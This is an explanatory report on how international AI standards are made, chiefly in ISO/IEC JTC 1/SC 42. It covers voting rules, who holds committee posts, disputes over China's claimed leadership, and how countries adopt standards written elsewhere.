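# Who leads, follows, advises and pays in international AI standard-setting

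## How an international AI standard is made, and who may take part

International artificial intelligence (AI) standard-setting means agreeing across borders on terms, methods and requirements for building, testing and managing AI systems. Committees of national standards bodies do the formal work. Regional organisations, government AI institutes and the companies that build the models also produce rules and methods that others adopt, often before any committee has voted. In 2017, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created a joint committee for the formal work on AI. That work matters more now that laws such as the European Union's AI Act rely on standards for technical detail.

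A standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, such as the thread of a screw, the steps of an audit or the meaning of a term. A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has approved through a set procedure. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. A de facto standard is a practice that has no formal approval but that others copy because leading firms or institutes use it. One example is the system card, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran.

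Formal standards differ from both laws and declarations. A law binds people whether or not they agree to it, and a state enforces it. A declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed in 2023, commits governments politically but contains almost nothing an auditor could check. A formal standard can be detailed enough to audit and still be voluntary, and other rules can give it legal force. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the law. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are expected to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a voluntary standard can end up in the regulations of countries that did not help write it.

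### The organisations

ISO, a non-governmental federation in Geneva with one member per country, covers nearly every industry. The IEC has a similar structure and covers electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee for AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies can join its technical work. It calls its standards Recommendations. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individuals and companies, rather than countries, draft standards and vote on them. Regional standards bodies make or align standards for a group of countries. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is working on standards for the AI Act. AI safety institutes,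 such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI and study how to test it. They don't approve formal standards, but the methods they share, partly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can become de facto standards.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42005, an SC 42 project, illustrates the formal route. It gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. The committee agreed in April 2022 to put the idea to a ballot (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), and the finished text came out in May 2025.

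SC 42 made that standard under older rules. On 5 October 2026, a single rulebook, the 21st edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, replaced the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) had announced. The thresholds below come from the new rulebook and would apply to a project like 42005 if someone proposed it today.

Under ISO/IEC (2026), a proposal for a new work item may come only from a national body, the committee's own secretariat, another committee, the technical management board or its advisory groups, the chief executive, or an outside organisation in "category A liaison". Organisations with that status may attend meetings, comment and nominate experts, but not vote. Companies cannot submit proposals themselves or become liaison organisations, which must be not-for-profit. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable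 AI models) therefore has to persuade a national body or work through an association. Suitable associations include MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI. ISO lists both in category A with SC 42, alongside IEEE, the ITU, the European Commission and the OECD, the intergovernmental body for mostly rich economies. The OECD has already used its liaison status to get a project of its own onto SC 42's programme.

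The proposer must justify the work, supply a first draft or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. The participating members then vote. These are the national bodies that have promised to take an active part and must vote on every formal question. Observing members receive the proposal for information only. The ballot lasts 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens it after consulting the proposer and the administration. Two conditions apply in a committee of SC 42's size:

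- two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve;
- at least five of those that approve must also commit experts to the work.

In the vote to start a project, abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without a written reason. If all 49 of SC 42's participating members vote, 33 approvals are enough, and if 19 abstain, 20 are enough. The project can then go ahead with drafters from only five countries, about a tenth of the participating members.

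A working group writes the text. National bodies appoint most of its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity, not as national representatives. The group works by consensus under a convenor. The project leader manages the document, and a project editor, if the committee appoints one, maintains its text. When the group agrees on a working draft, the whole committee receives it as a committee draft and normally has eight weeks to comment.

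ISO and IEC expect national bodies to settle the technical content at the committee stage. Within four weeks of the deadline for comments, the secretariat circulates all the comments with a plan to discuss them at a meeting, issue a revised draft, or move on to the next stage. The committee must respond to every comment but need not accept it. If two participating members object to a plan to revise or move on, the draft must go to a meeting. Successive drafts circulate until the chair judges that there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned.

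The committee's leadership decides who counts as an important part of the interests concerned, and it may record an objection and carry on. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not "a right to veto", although a member can appeal. In case of doubt, a two-thirds vote of participating members may settle whether the draft goes forward. The chair can also skip the committee stage, and under the new rules can do so without asking the committee for a decision.

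Next, the enquiry draft goes to every national body in ISO and IEC for a 12-week vote, including observing members and countries outside the committee. Each country has one vote, even if separate organisations represent it in ISO and IEC. A national body that votes "no" must give technical reasons, and it may not vote "yes" on condition that the text changes. A country that objects to a draft on ethical or political grounds must therefore state its objection in technical terms. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager discusses them with the national body, and a dispute they cannot settle goes to the technical management board.

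After the vote, the working group goes through the comments again. A draft that passes and needs no technical change goes straight to publication. If the draft passes but the group changes its technical content, the committee either holds another enquiry vote or sends out a final draft for a six-week yes-or-no vote with the same majorities. Nobody can change the technical content during the final vote, and the committee keeps the comments for the next revision. A draft that fails can return to an earlier stage, be published as a Technical Specification (a lesser document for subjects still in development), or be cancelled.

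The three ballots and one comment period take 38 weeks in total at their default lengths, not counting drafting and revision. ISO (2026) told its members in May that projects must now reach the approval stage within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, with a single extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. ISO/IEC 42005 took about 37 months from the decision to hold a ballot to publication. It would probably have met the new limit, though narrowly, because the 36 months begin only once a project is on the work programme. Preparatory work can add years. SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management system standard for AI in October 2019 and published the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023.

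A shorter "adoption process" now lets ISO and IEC take over an existing document from outside if it fills a recognised gap in the work programme. A practice that spread informally can then become a formal standard without a committee drafting the text from scratch, provided that someone has described it in a suitable document and an eligible body submits that document.

### An enquiry ballot with 49 members

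An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and "no" votes make up no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, whoever casts them. Neither count includes abstentions or "no" votes without technical comments. The cases below are invented but use SC 42's real membership of 49 participating and 26 observing members.

| Votes | In favour among participating members | "No" among all votes | Result |
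|---|---|---|---|
| 49 participating members vote: 36 yes, 13 no | 73.5% | 26.5% | Fails |
| The same, but one "no" has no technical comment | 75.0% | 25.0% | Passes |
| 36 yes, 13 no, and 11 observing members vote yes | 73.5% | 21.7% | Passes |
| 32 yes, 17 no, and all 26 observing members vote yes | 65.3% | 22.7% | Fails |

When only participating members vote, the one-quarter test is harder to meet, and 13 of 49 countries can block a draft. Votes from observing members can overcome such a block, but they cannot save a draft without the support of two-thirds of the participating members. A single missing technical comment can also change the result, so a country that wants to oppose a draft effectively needs people who can write a technical objection.

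### Who belongs to SC 42

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) put the membership at 75 national bodies (49 participating and 26 observing), about 15 percent more than a year before. More than 800 experts work across its groups, and about 250 people attend each plenary, half of them online. Developing countries make up a third or slightly more of the national bodies (the plan gives both "33%" and ">33%").

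The number of organisations in category A liaison with SC 42 rose from 19 in November 2024 to 23 in September 2025, and ISO's current list has 26. ISO also says that 59 SC 42 standards contribute to the United Nations' development goals. The plan listed 40 publications, but the two figures may have been counted differently.

These totals somewhat overstate how broad participation is. The developing-country share combines participating and observing members, so it does not show how many of those countries can vote on new projects or have people in the working groups. Participating status also carries obligations. A member that misses a required ballot, or skips two meetings in a row and has no expert in the technical work, gets a reminder and can then drop to observing status. The rules encourage a national body to abstain when it lacks expert input, and abstaining does not put its status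 at risk. A country can therefore remain a participating member for years without influencing the text of any standard.

National bodies also differ in whether they are private or part of the state. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the British Standards Institution (BSI) are private organisations, while the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is part of the government. The World Bank has found that governments dominate the national standards bodies of developing countries. If this is true of SC 42's newer members, its growth has brought in more state bodies than private ones.

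Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, but its government does not necessarily control that vote. ISO and IEC ask each national body to take account of all relevant interests at home, but largely let it decide how. It usually does so through a domestic "mirror committee", which settles the country's position. Where the national body is private, companies may have the most influence on that position, and the government may be one of several participants. Where the body is a state agency, the vote can simply reflect government policy. In the ITU, by contrast, the members are states.

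### What SC 42 works on

Very little of SC 42's programme concerns frontier models. Its five working groups deal with foundations and terminology, data, trustworthiness, use cases, and computational methods. Joint groups with other committees work on testing, health, functional safety, language processing, finance and certification schemes. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors who certify against it. Other recent documents cover data quality, the treatment of bias, explainability and environmental effects.

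Of the 61 projects active in September 2025, 17 were new that year. Their subjects include the reporting of AI incidents, the testing of AI systems (a multi-part series), the risks of generative AI, and the quality of the data that generative systems produce. The data group also planned to start work within a year on data management for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Older projects touch on the controllability of automated systems and on human oversight. But no project title in the plan refers to tests for dangerous capabilities, the protection of model weights (the files that hold a trained model), or systems that escape their developers' control. The closest entry is a "potential AGI related topic" that working group 5, on computational methods, listed for five years ahead or more. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that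 matches people across most intellectual work. Five years from the plan's date is 2030, and a project proposed then might not reach the approval stage until 2033.

SC 42's standards have some bearing on frontier developers. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of every kind, so a frontier developer can seek certification. But the auditor certifies how the company manages its AI work, and a company can meet the standard while nobody outside it knows what its newest model can do.

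### Four roles

A jurisdiction, meaning a country or a bloc such as the EU, can take four roles in all this.

A jurisdiction leads when its organisations or nationals decide what gets written and when it moves forward. In SC 42, that means proposing projects and supplying first drafts, or holding a post such as chair, secretariat, convenor or project editor. The people in these posts must set their national position aside, so a post gives a country influence over the agenda and text but no extra vote. Outside the formal committees, a jurisdiction leads when others copy methods its institutes or companies devised.

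Following means using a text that others wrote, for instance by republishing it as a national standard, which every ISO and IEC member has the right to do, or by referring to it in law or public purchasing. A follower may well have voted on the text, but it did not steer the drafting.

Supplying expertise means sending people who draft, comment or test but do not hold the posts that control the agenda. Typical examples are an ordinary working-group expert and a government laboratory that runs trials of a test method other people designed.

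This report counts a country as a payer if it funds work beyond its own membership dues and delegates, such as travel for another country's experts or research that a committee needs. Every member pays dues, which provide most of the budget of the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva, so paying them does not distinguish one country's role from another's.

A jurisdiction can hold several of these roles at once, each in a particular forum or project. The United States both leads and pays in SC 42, because ANSI runs the secretariat and has to find the resources for it. American experts also work on drafts that people from other countries edit, and the United States follows when an American body republishes one of the resulting texts as a national standard.

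## Leading: chairs, secretariats and drafts

Several countries usually share the leadership jobs within one committee: chairing it, running its secretariat, convening a working group, editing a text and proposing new work. These jobs carry different powers, so a country said to "lead" a standard may have a lot of influence over it or only a little.

### What each job allows

The chair runs the committee's meetings, judges consensus and can shorten or skip some stages. ISO's Technical Management Board appoints the chairs of ISO's main committees. It also creates and closes committees, allocates secretariats to countries and revises the Directives, according to *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告*, Ohde's (2026) report for Japan's economy ministry. ISO/TC 154 (2026), the committee for data and documents in commerce and administration, announced in March that Pan Wei of SAC had become its chair under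 a board resolution. SC 42 is a subcommittee, so its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, chooses its chair. JTC 1 appointed Wael William Diab of the United States in the same 2017 resolution that proposed SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

The ISO/IEC Directives require a chair to act in a purely international capacity. A chair cannot, for example, also serve as a delegate of their own national body in the same committee.

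A secretariat belongs to a national body rather than to a person. Its committee manager circulates documents, opens and closes ballots and records decisions. The secretariat must be as neutral as the chair, but the national body that runs it can still vote as it likes, as any other member can. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat and votes as the US member. At the committee's meeting in Versailles in October 2024, the United States objected to balloting four of six proposed projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The plenary approved all six ballots, so ANSI's committee manager had to launch them.

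The committee sets many deadlines by resolution, so running the secretariat does not give a country control of the timetable either. In Versailles the committee gave a project on classifying AI methods nine more months, over a British objection.

A convenor decides when a working group's experts agree and takes their recommendations to the plenary, but cannot approve a standard. At the Versailles meeting, Filip's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024) proposed a liaison with ISO's committee on graphical symbols and requested a ballot on a template for documenting ethical issues. Members approved both. Some committees delegate more to their working groups. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2, which handles character sets, authorised a working group to prepare the responses to ballot comments on one project, revise its text and recommend the next step without waiting for a plenary.

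Editors have the same duty of neutrality and are supposed to write down what the group has agreed. But they choose many of the words that others comment on, and a sentence that nobody challenges stays in. An editor whose country supplied the first draft can keep much of it without breaking any rule. The committee is the check on editors, since it appoints them by resolution and can decline to reappoint them.

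A national body that proposes new work has no duty to be neutral and may openly pursue a national interest. It chooses the title, the scope and the first outline. The scope matters most, because it limits what later commenters can reasonably ask for. The proposer also nominates the project leader, so one country can supply both the outline and the person in charge of it.

### Who holds SC 42's posts

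ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027, when he will have led the committee for about ten years. Older lists of convenors include some outdated names. JTC 1's list of November 2024 names Paul Cotton of Canada as convenor of working group 1 and Fumihiro Maruyama of Japan as convenor of working group 4, but the Versailles plenary had already chosen their successors for 2025 to 2027.

| Post | Holder | Country | Term or latest listing |
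|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Wael William Diab | United States | To end of 2027 |
| Secretariat | ANSI | United States | Listed in 2026 |
| WG 1, foundations and terminology | Marta Janczarki | Ireland | 2025–2027 |
| WG 2, data | David Boyd | United States | Listed November 2024 |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | David Filip | Ireland | 2025–2027 |
| WG 4, use cases | Nobuhiro Hosokawa | Japan | 2025–2027 |
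| WG 5, computational methods | Ning Sun | China | Listed November 2024 |
| Joint group on testing | Adam Leon Smith | United Kingdom | 2025–2027 |
| Joint group on health | Shusaku Tsumoto | Japan | Listed November 2024 |
| Joint group on functional safety | Riccardo Mariani | Italy | Listed November 2024 |
| Joint group on language processing | Lauriane Aufrant | France | Listed November 2024 |
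| Joint group on certification schemes | Martina Paul | Switzerland | Listed November 2024 |

The post-holders listed in November 2024 may have changed since. Some joint groups have a second convenor from the partner committee. One of these second convenors, Avashlin Moodley of South Africa, is the only African convenor.

Ireland convenes two of the five main working groups, as many as the United States and China combined. A small country can therefore lead if it has people willing to do the work for years. The chair's term and at least four convenorships end in 2027, so the balance between countries could change quickly then.

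Editorships are spread more widely. The Versailles plenary reappointed editors or co-editors to 27 posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, and South Korea had three. The United States, which held the chair and the secretariat, had two, as did China, India and Canada. Australia, Austria, France and Sweden had one each.

### Resolution 351: a proposal with a Chinese editor

In Versailles, working group 2 recommended a new standard for describing machine-learning models. Resolution 351 asked the committee manager to put it to a twelve-week ballot, based on a completed proposal form and a draft outline, and supported Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. Ma had edited an SC 42 report on computational approaches to AI in 2020. The standard would set out what documentation should accompany a model throughout its life, and would apply to any organisation that develops, provides or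 uses one. It may overlap with what developers now put in system cards.

The United Kingdom and the United States objected, and Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg and Sweden abstained. The ballot still opened on 20 November 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25623*, an entry in an online standards catalogue. The proposal passed, and the project joined SC 42's programme on 29 April 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 25623* from the Serbian standards body, ISS, and *Artificial intelligence* from the German one, DIN. The American national body could not stop the project, even though one American convened the working group that recommended it and another chaired the committee.

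On 22 June 2026, almost 14 months after the project was registered on the programme, ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project.

The same plenary requested ballots on five other new projects, and all six were on the programme by June 2026.

| Proposed subject | Editor from | Objections | Abstentions | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US | 7 | Registered |
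| Removing identities from training data | India | US | 1 | Registered |
| Assessing reliability | India | Australia, UK, US | 3 | Working draft |
| Template for ethical issues | South Korea | Germany, UK | 2 | Committee draft |
| Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 | Registered |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | 4 | Registered |

The resolutions do not record why members objected, but the pattern does not look like a campaign against China. The proposal with the most objections had an Indian editor, and the United Kingdom opposed projects with editors from three Asian countries. All six nominees came from Asia, whereas Europe and Asia each held 11 of the 27 existing editorships. Six proposals from one meeting are too few to establish a trend, but they show that Asian experts can get new work started even when several Western members object.

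### China's count of 78

On 24 November 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the regulator to which SAC belongs, claimed a much larger role. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reported that SAMR had led work on 29 "foundational and common" standards on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The other 49 covered particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and involved 15 Chinese technical bodies.

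SAMR counted standards whose development China leads, whether or not they had been published. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, Fu's (2026) report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives examples of both. ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality, came out in 2024, while a smart-city standard with experts from 16 countries had only been approved as a project. Neither Xinhua nor Fu reported how many of the 78 were finished. SAMR also pointed to a guideline on the risks of generative AI that China had "jointly developed" with other countries, but the SC 42 project with a matching title was still a committee draft in June.

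It is also unclear which jobs count as leading. ISO/IEC 5259-4 is one part of a six-part series, and in October 2024 the editors of three other parts came from Japan, South Korea and the United States. Working group 2 produced the series, and both of its listed convenors, past and present, are American. Several countries could truthfully claim to have led some of this work. The United States also runs the SC 42 secretariat, and if that counted as leading, it would lead all of the committee's work.

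Not all 78 standards belong to SC 42, either. Fu places the 29 foundational standards at ISO and IEC level but doesn't name the committees. The sectoral examples include logistics and water management, which have their own committees.

Two coincidences make the figures easy to misread. Fu reports that China is also translating 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages, which is a separate count. China's domestic AI committee is also called SC42, so a Chinese count of "SC42 standards" may refer to national ones. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, reported that this committee's standards week in December 2025 drew more than 400 people.

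In June 2026, ISO listed 43 published SC 42 documents and 49 projects in development, or 92 items in all, excluding one withdrawn document. If all 29 foundational standards belonged to SC 42, China would lead about 32 percent of the committee's 92 items. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 29 may belong to other committees and SC 42 may have added projects between June and November.

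This upper bound is rough because the two counts may not use the same unit. ISO lists amendments and new editions separately from the documents they change. Excluding those eight entries lowers the total to 84 and raises the upper bound to about 35 percent. If "leads" includes co-editing or convening, China's share of sole editorships could be far smaller.

China's share of editorships is much lower. Chinese experts held two of the 27 posts that SC 42 renewed in October 2024, or about 7 percent. That share undercounts China's past work, because the list no longer included published standards, and it excludes any projects China has won since. Even so, a rise from 7 percent to 32 percent in two years is hard to explain unless the higher figure uses a broad definition of leading or includes many standards from other committees.

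### Studies of leadership across ISO and IEC

Two wider surveys do not rely on a government's own definition, though both have gaps. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett 2024), a study for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, uses two decades of annual reports and archived web pages to count secretariats and convenorships in ISO. It does not count chairs, editors or proposals. China's total rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-largest share of any country. OECD members still held 84 percent of the posts, and all other countries except China held 4.5 percent, which leaves between 11 and 12 percent for China.

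In the IEC, China ran 15 secretariats in 2024, up from six in 2012. Germany had 38 and the United States 27.

Barrett then compared leadership with patents in force and with scientific and engineering articles, both rough measures of a country's innovation output. On these measures, China's rise largely matched the growth of its economy and research, while OECD countries, especially European ones, held more posts than their output would predict. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, so the comparison is better evidence that China's rise is unsurprising than of what its fair share would be.

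SESEC's *Participation in ISO* covers 100 ISO committees related to digital technology, with data from 1 November 2021. China was a member of all 100 but ran the secretariats of only seven. The United States ran 24, Germany 16 and Japan 14. SESEC gives its source only as "Chinese Media", and the committees extend to nanotechnology and digital photography, so the exact shares are less reliable than the broader finding that China joined far more committees than it led.

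SESEC put the number of Chinese secretariats across ISO at 68 in 2021. If that number had changed little by 2023, about 300 of the 373 posts in Barrett's count were convenorships. Most of China's rise would then have come in working groups, where a convenor has a say over a few texts, rather than in secretariats, which run whole committees. Barrett's total counts both kinds of post equally.

In 2021, China ran none of JTC 1's subcommittees. It now runs SC 43, on brain-computer interfaces, where ISO lists SAC as the secretariat and Yuntao Yu as chair until the end of 2027. The chair and secretariat of SC 42 are still American.

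### Can a state capture a committee?

A state captures a committee when it steers the committee's work toward its own aims at the expense of other members. Barrett describes accusations that China does this through both state bodies and companies. The accusers cite SAC's place inside the government, and subsidies or tax credits that reward companies for the number of experts they send or proposals they submit.

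Rewards of that kind encourage large numbers of proposals, and the rules on new projects allow them. Abstentions do not count, and Resolution 351 drew seven at the plenary. A country that keeps submitting proposals can therefore fill much of a programme without winning over most of the membership, as long as five members supply experts for each proposal.

The usual reply is that no leader can get a text through alone, because a biased draft has to survive comments and votes from other countries. Barrett cites experts at the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who argue that talk of Chinese domination ignores how these organisations work and what participants experience. The US record in Versailles supports this, since holding the chair and the secretariat did not help the United States block projects it opposed.

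China has also met resistance where it leads. When JTC 1 met in Chengdu in November 2025, Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of SC 43, and its chair, Yu, had to answer them. An ad hoc group was to clarify the scope, according to SESEC, whose report draws on a Chinese account of the delegation's achievements. But at the same meeting, JTC 1 set up a group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain) at China's urging, with a Chinese convenor. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) renewed the group the following May and asked it to look for areas that might need standards.

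The reply is therefore stronger on texts than on agendas. A country has to persuade many others to accept biased wording, but needs much less support to get its preferred subjects on the programme. This holds for any well-organised member, and others besides China have national aims. Barrett notes that the United States, the EU and Australia all now have strategies that call for standards to reflect their values.

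Barrett concludes that any capture of ISO or the IEC is "yet to become apparent" but could emerge later. That seems right, but a count of posts could hardly have revealed capture. To detect it, someone would have to compare what a country first proposed with what the members approved, and find out who pushed for the changes. The nationality of the office-holders might not show who that was. Barrett points out that a single multinational could pay for experts in several national delegations, and that the available data record countries rather than employers. He recommends that standards bodies publish more of their votes, proposals and contributions.

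## Following: adopting standards that others wrote

Following, or using a standard that others wrote, takes four main forms, and they bind a country to very different degrees.

### Four forms of following

In an identical adoption, a national standards body republishes an international text under a national number without changing its substance. Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, in February 2024 (Standards Australia, 2024), about two months after it was published. Kenya adopts standards in bulk. In The Kenya Gazette's *Declaration of Kenya Standards* (2024), the National Standards Council declared a long list of texts, most of them from ISO and IEC, to be Kenya Standards. The list includes standards for surgical gloves and weather balloons, as well as two for AI, one on the life cycle of data and the other on evaluating the quality of AI systems.

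An adoption with changes keeps the international text but alters some of its technical content. A national body can go further and write its own document, borrowing from international ones. The Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of practice for AI Applications* (2024), for example, is a draft national code whose drafters consulted the Kenyan editions of ISO/IEC 42001 and of ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications.

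The third form is reference in national law or public purchasing. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) ranks the legal options from most to least flexible:

- the law tells a body to develop standards;
- the law sets a requirement, such as a limit on sulphates, and accepts a standard as one way of meeting it;
- the law requires conformity with a named standard, in either a dated edition or the latest one;
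- the law copies the text of the standard, in whole or in part.

EU harmonised standards belong to the second type. In the third, if a law requires the latest edition of a standard, the committee that revises the standard also changes the law, and the national parliament has no say. Citing a dated edition avoids this but can leave companies working to an old text. Purchasing rules are milder, because they affect only companies that want government contracts. South Korea began using them in 1961 to favour products certified to its national standards.

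Finally, exporters may comply with a standard even when their own government has made no decision about it. The World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?* gives a Kenyan coffee grower who sells to Europe as one example. A software company whose foreign customers ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be in the same position.

### Why countries follow

World Trade Organization (WTO) law gives governments one reason to adopt standards that others wrote. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government writing a technical regulation, meaning a mandatory rule for products, must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis if one exists or is nearly complete. The government is exempt if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental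 technological problems. Legitimate objectives include national security, health, safety, environmental protection and the prevention of deceptive practices. Under Article 12.4, developing countries need not use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

The duty can apply even to a member that never agreed to the standard. In *EC – Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged an EU rule that kept Peruvian exporters from selling a Pacific species as sardines. The EU argued that the international food standard Peru relied on did not count because the body that issued it had not adopted it by consensus. The WTO's Appellate Body held that consensus was unnecessary and ruled for Peru.

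The rule applies less widely in AI. It does not require a government to regulate or to republish any standard. Because the agreement covers goods, the rule applies more clearly to the AI in a medical device than to a chatbot sold as an online service.

Market access may matter more. The World Bank estimates that non-tariff measures, most of them related to standards, now affect nearly 90 percent of world trade, up from 15 percent in the late 1990s. This figure includes all trade subject to such measures, whether or not they restrict it. If a country's standards match the international ones, its companies don't have to make separate products for home and export. In *Colombia adopts the first certifiable international standard for AI systems*, the law firm Baker McKenzie expects certification to that standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to help Colombian companies stand out abroad and meet new regulations.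 But Colombian companies could presumably have sought certification without national adoption, so adoption may have done more for publicity than for market access.

Writing standards independently is also expensive. The World Bank's *International Standards Proliferate, Reshaping Global Economy* (2025) counts more than 7,000 standards issued by the main international bodies in 2024. No country could write its own version of each.

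National standards bodies can also have a financial motive. In lower-middle-income countries, testing and certification provide nearly 40 percent of these bodies' revenue, according to the World Bank. A body that sells certificates has a reason to adopt standards that companies can be certified against, whether or not the country needs them.

### The Brussels effect and its critics

Countries may also follow the European Union. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the worldwide influence of EU rules, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, examines whether the AI Act will have this effect. EU rules spread when other governments copy them, as Brazil partly did with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or when companies apply them everywhere because one version of a product costs less than several, as Apple and Google did with the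 GDPR.

The second channel requires a large EU market and capable regulators who are willing to set strict rules. It also requires that companies cannot move their business away from European customers, and that making a separate product for Europe costs too much to be worthwhile.

Crum doubts that AI meets the last condition. Suppliers can tailor AI for cars, medical devices or phone apps to each country, and he expects the market to be more fragmented than the market for internet platforms. He also thinks the AI Act is a poor template. Apart from a list of banned uses and a few transparency rules, it mostly sets procedures and leaves the detail to later standards and codes. It also regulates high-risk systems and general-purpose models in quite different ways.

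His alternative is "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which no jurisdiction sets the rules for the others. Each pursues broadly shared goals with its own methods, watches the others' results and copies what seems to work. The EU would learn from other countries about as much as they learn from it. Rules might converge over time, or stay different where conditions differ.

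Crum's argument about separate versions is stronger for applications than for general-purpose models. A supplier can adapt a hiring tool to each market fairly cheaply. A company that has spent heavily on training one large model has little reason to train another for Europe, and it can use the tests and documents it prepares for EU regulators in other markets too, at little extra cost. The company could still withhold the model from Europe, which would weaken the effect. Crum's article is also a forecast, since in August 2025 he judged it too early to measure the Act's influence.

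Crum cites Almada and Radu, who argue that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with a template designed for product safety. If they are right, a successful Brussels effect would spread a method that protects those rights badly.

European standards bodies also follow international ones, which fits Crum's account better than Bradford's. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2026. The edition's number includes "EN", which marks a European standard, so the text reached Slovenia through Europe's regional bodies after ISO and IEC had written it. Being a European standard does not by itself make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

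### Adapt, align, author

The World Bank's 2025 report recommends a sequence it calls "adapt, align, author". A country at an early stage of development first adapts international standards to what its companies and regulators can manage. It might set a basic tier of requirements and publish a timetable for stricter ones. If mandatory standards are too low, the public gets unsafe products and poor services. If they are too high, small companies close or move into the informal economy, prices rise, and officials enforce the rules unevenly or take bribes.

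When a country adapts an international standard, local industry may use the process to weaken it, and the weaker version can be hard to reverse. The World Bank therefore treats adaptation as a last resort, for cases where the country cannot yet raise its companies' capacity. Exporters need to meet the full international standard from the start, so the country may have to run two regimes at once.

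In the second stage, the country aligns its domestic rules with international standards as its capacity grows, which can be a gradual process. India, for example, tightened its emission rules for heavy vehicles over more than two decades, in stages similar to the EU's, though it skipped the fifth.

Aligning with international standards also depends on what the World Bank calls quality infrastructure: standards bodies, reliable measurement, testing and certification, and accreditation (checks on the certifiers). Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards, while Germany has 12,000.

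In the third stage, a country authors standards by proposing new ones or revising old ones to suit its own needs. A country can be at different stages in different sectors. Ethiopia is writing standards for teff, its local grain, while adapting foreign standards in other fields. The World Bank also advises countries to attend international committees before they have much expertise, so that they can explain their needs and learn how the work is done.

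### Who takes part

The World Bank and ISO surveyed 116 national standards bodies between March and June 2025. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, part of the same report, gives the results for 2024. "Delegates" means people sent to ISO committee plenaries.

| Income group | Bodies that answered | Committees joined, mean (median) | Delegates sent, mean (median) |
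|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 24 | 20 (3) | 9 (1) |
| Lower-middle | 28 of 42 | 41 (5) | 14 (3) |
| Upper-middle | 34 of 47 | 125 (48) | 65 (5) |
| High | 41 of 60 | 228 (70) | 525 (58) |

On average, high-income countries joined about 11 times as many committees as low-income ones but sent 58 times as many delegates, so committee memberships alone understate the gap. Participation also varied widely within each group. Half of the low-income bodies joined no more than three committees and sent at most one delegate. The survey may overstate poorer countries' participation, because bodies that do little international work may also have been less likely to answer.

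The World Bank also reports that low-income countries take part in 7 percent of ISO's technical committees and high-income countries in 84 percent. These percentages match the means in the table divided by ISO's 270 technical committees, but that denominator is too small. If a country could join at most 270 committees, 41 countries with a median of 70 could not have a mean above about 168. The counts must therefore include subcommittees, IEC committees or both. Adding ISO's 509 subcommittees to the denominator would lower the shares to about 3 and 29 percent but leave the 11-to-one ratio between the groups unchanged.

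Low-income countries are least represented in the sector that includes AI. They make up 1.4 percent of the countries on ISO's committees for information technology, graphics and photography, compared with 13.1 percent in food and agriculture. SC 42's own figure for developing countries, about one-third, is much higher, partly because it includes middle-income countries.

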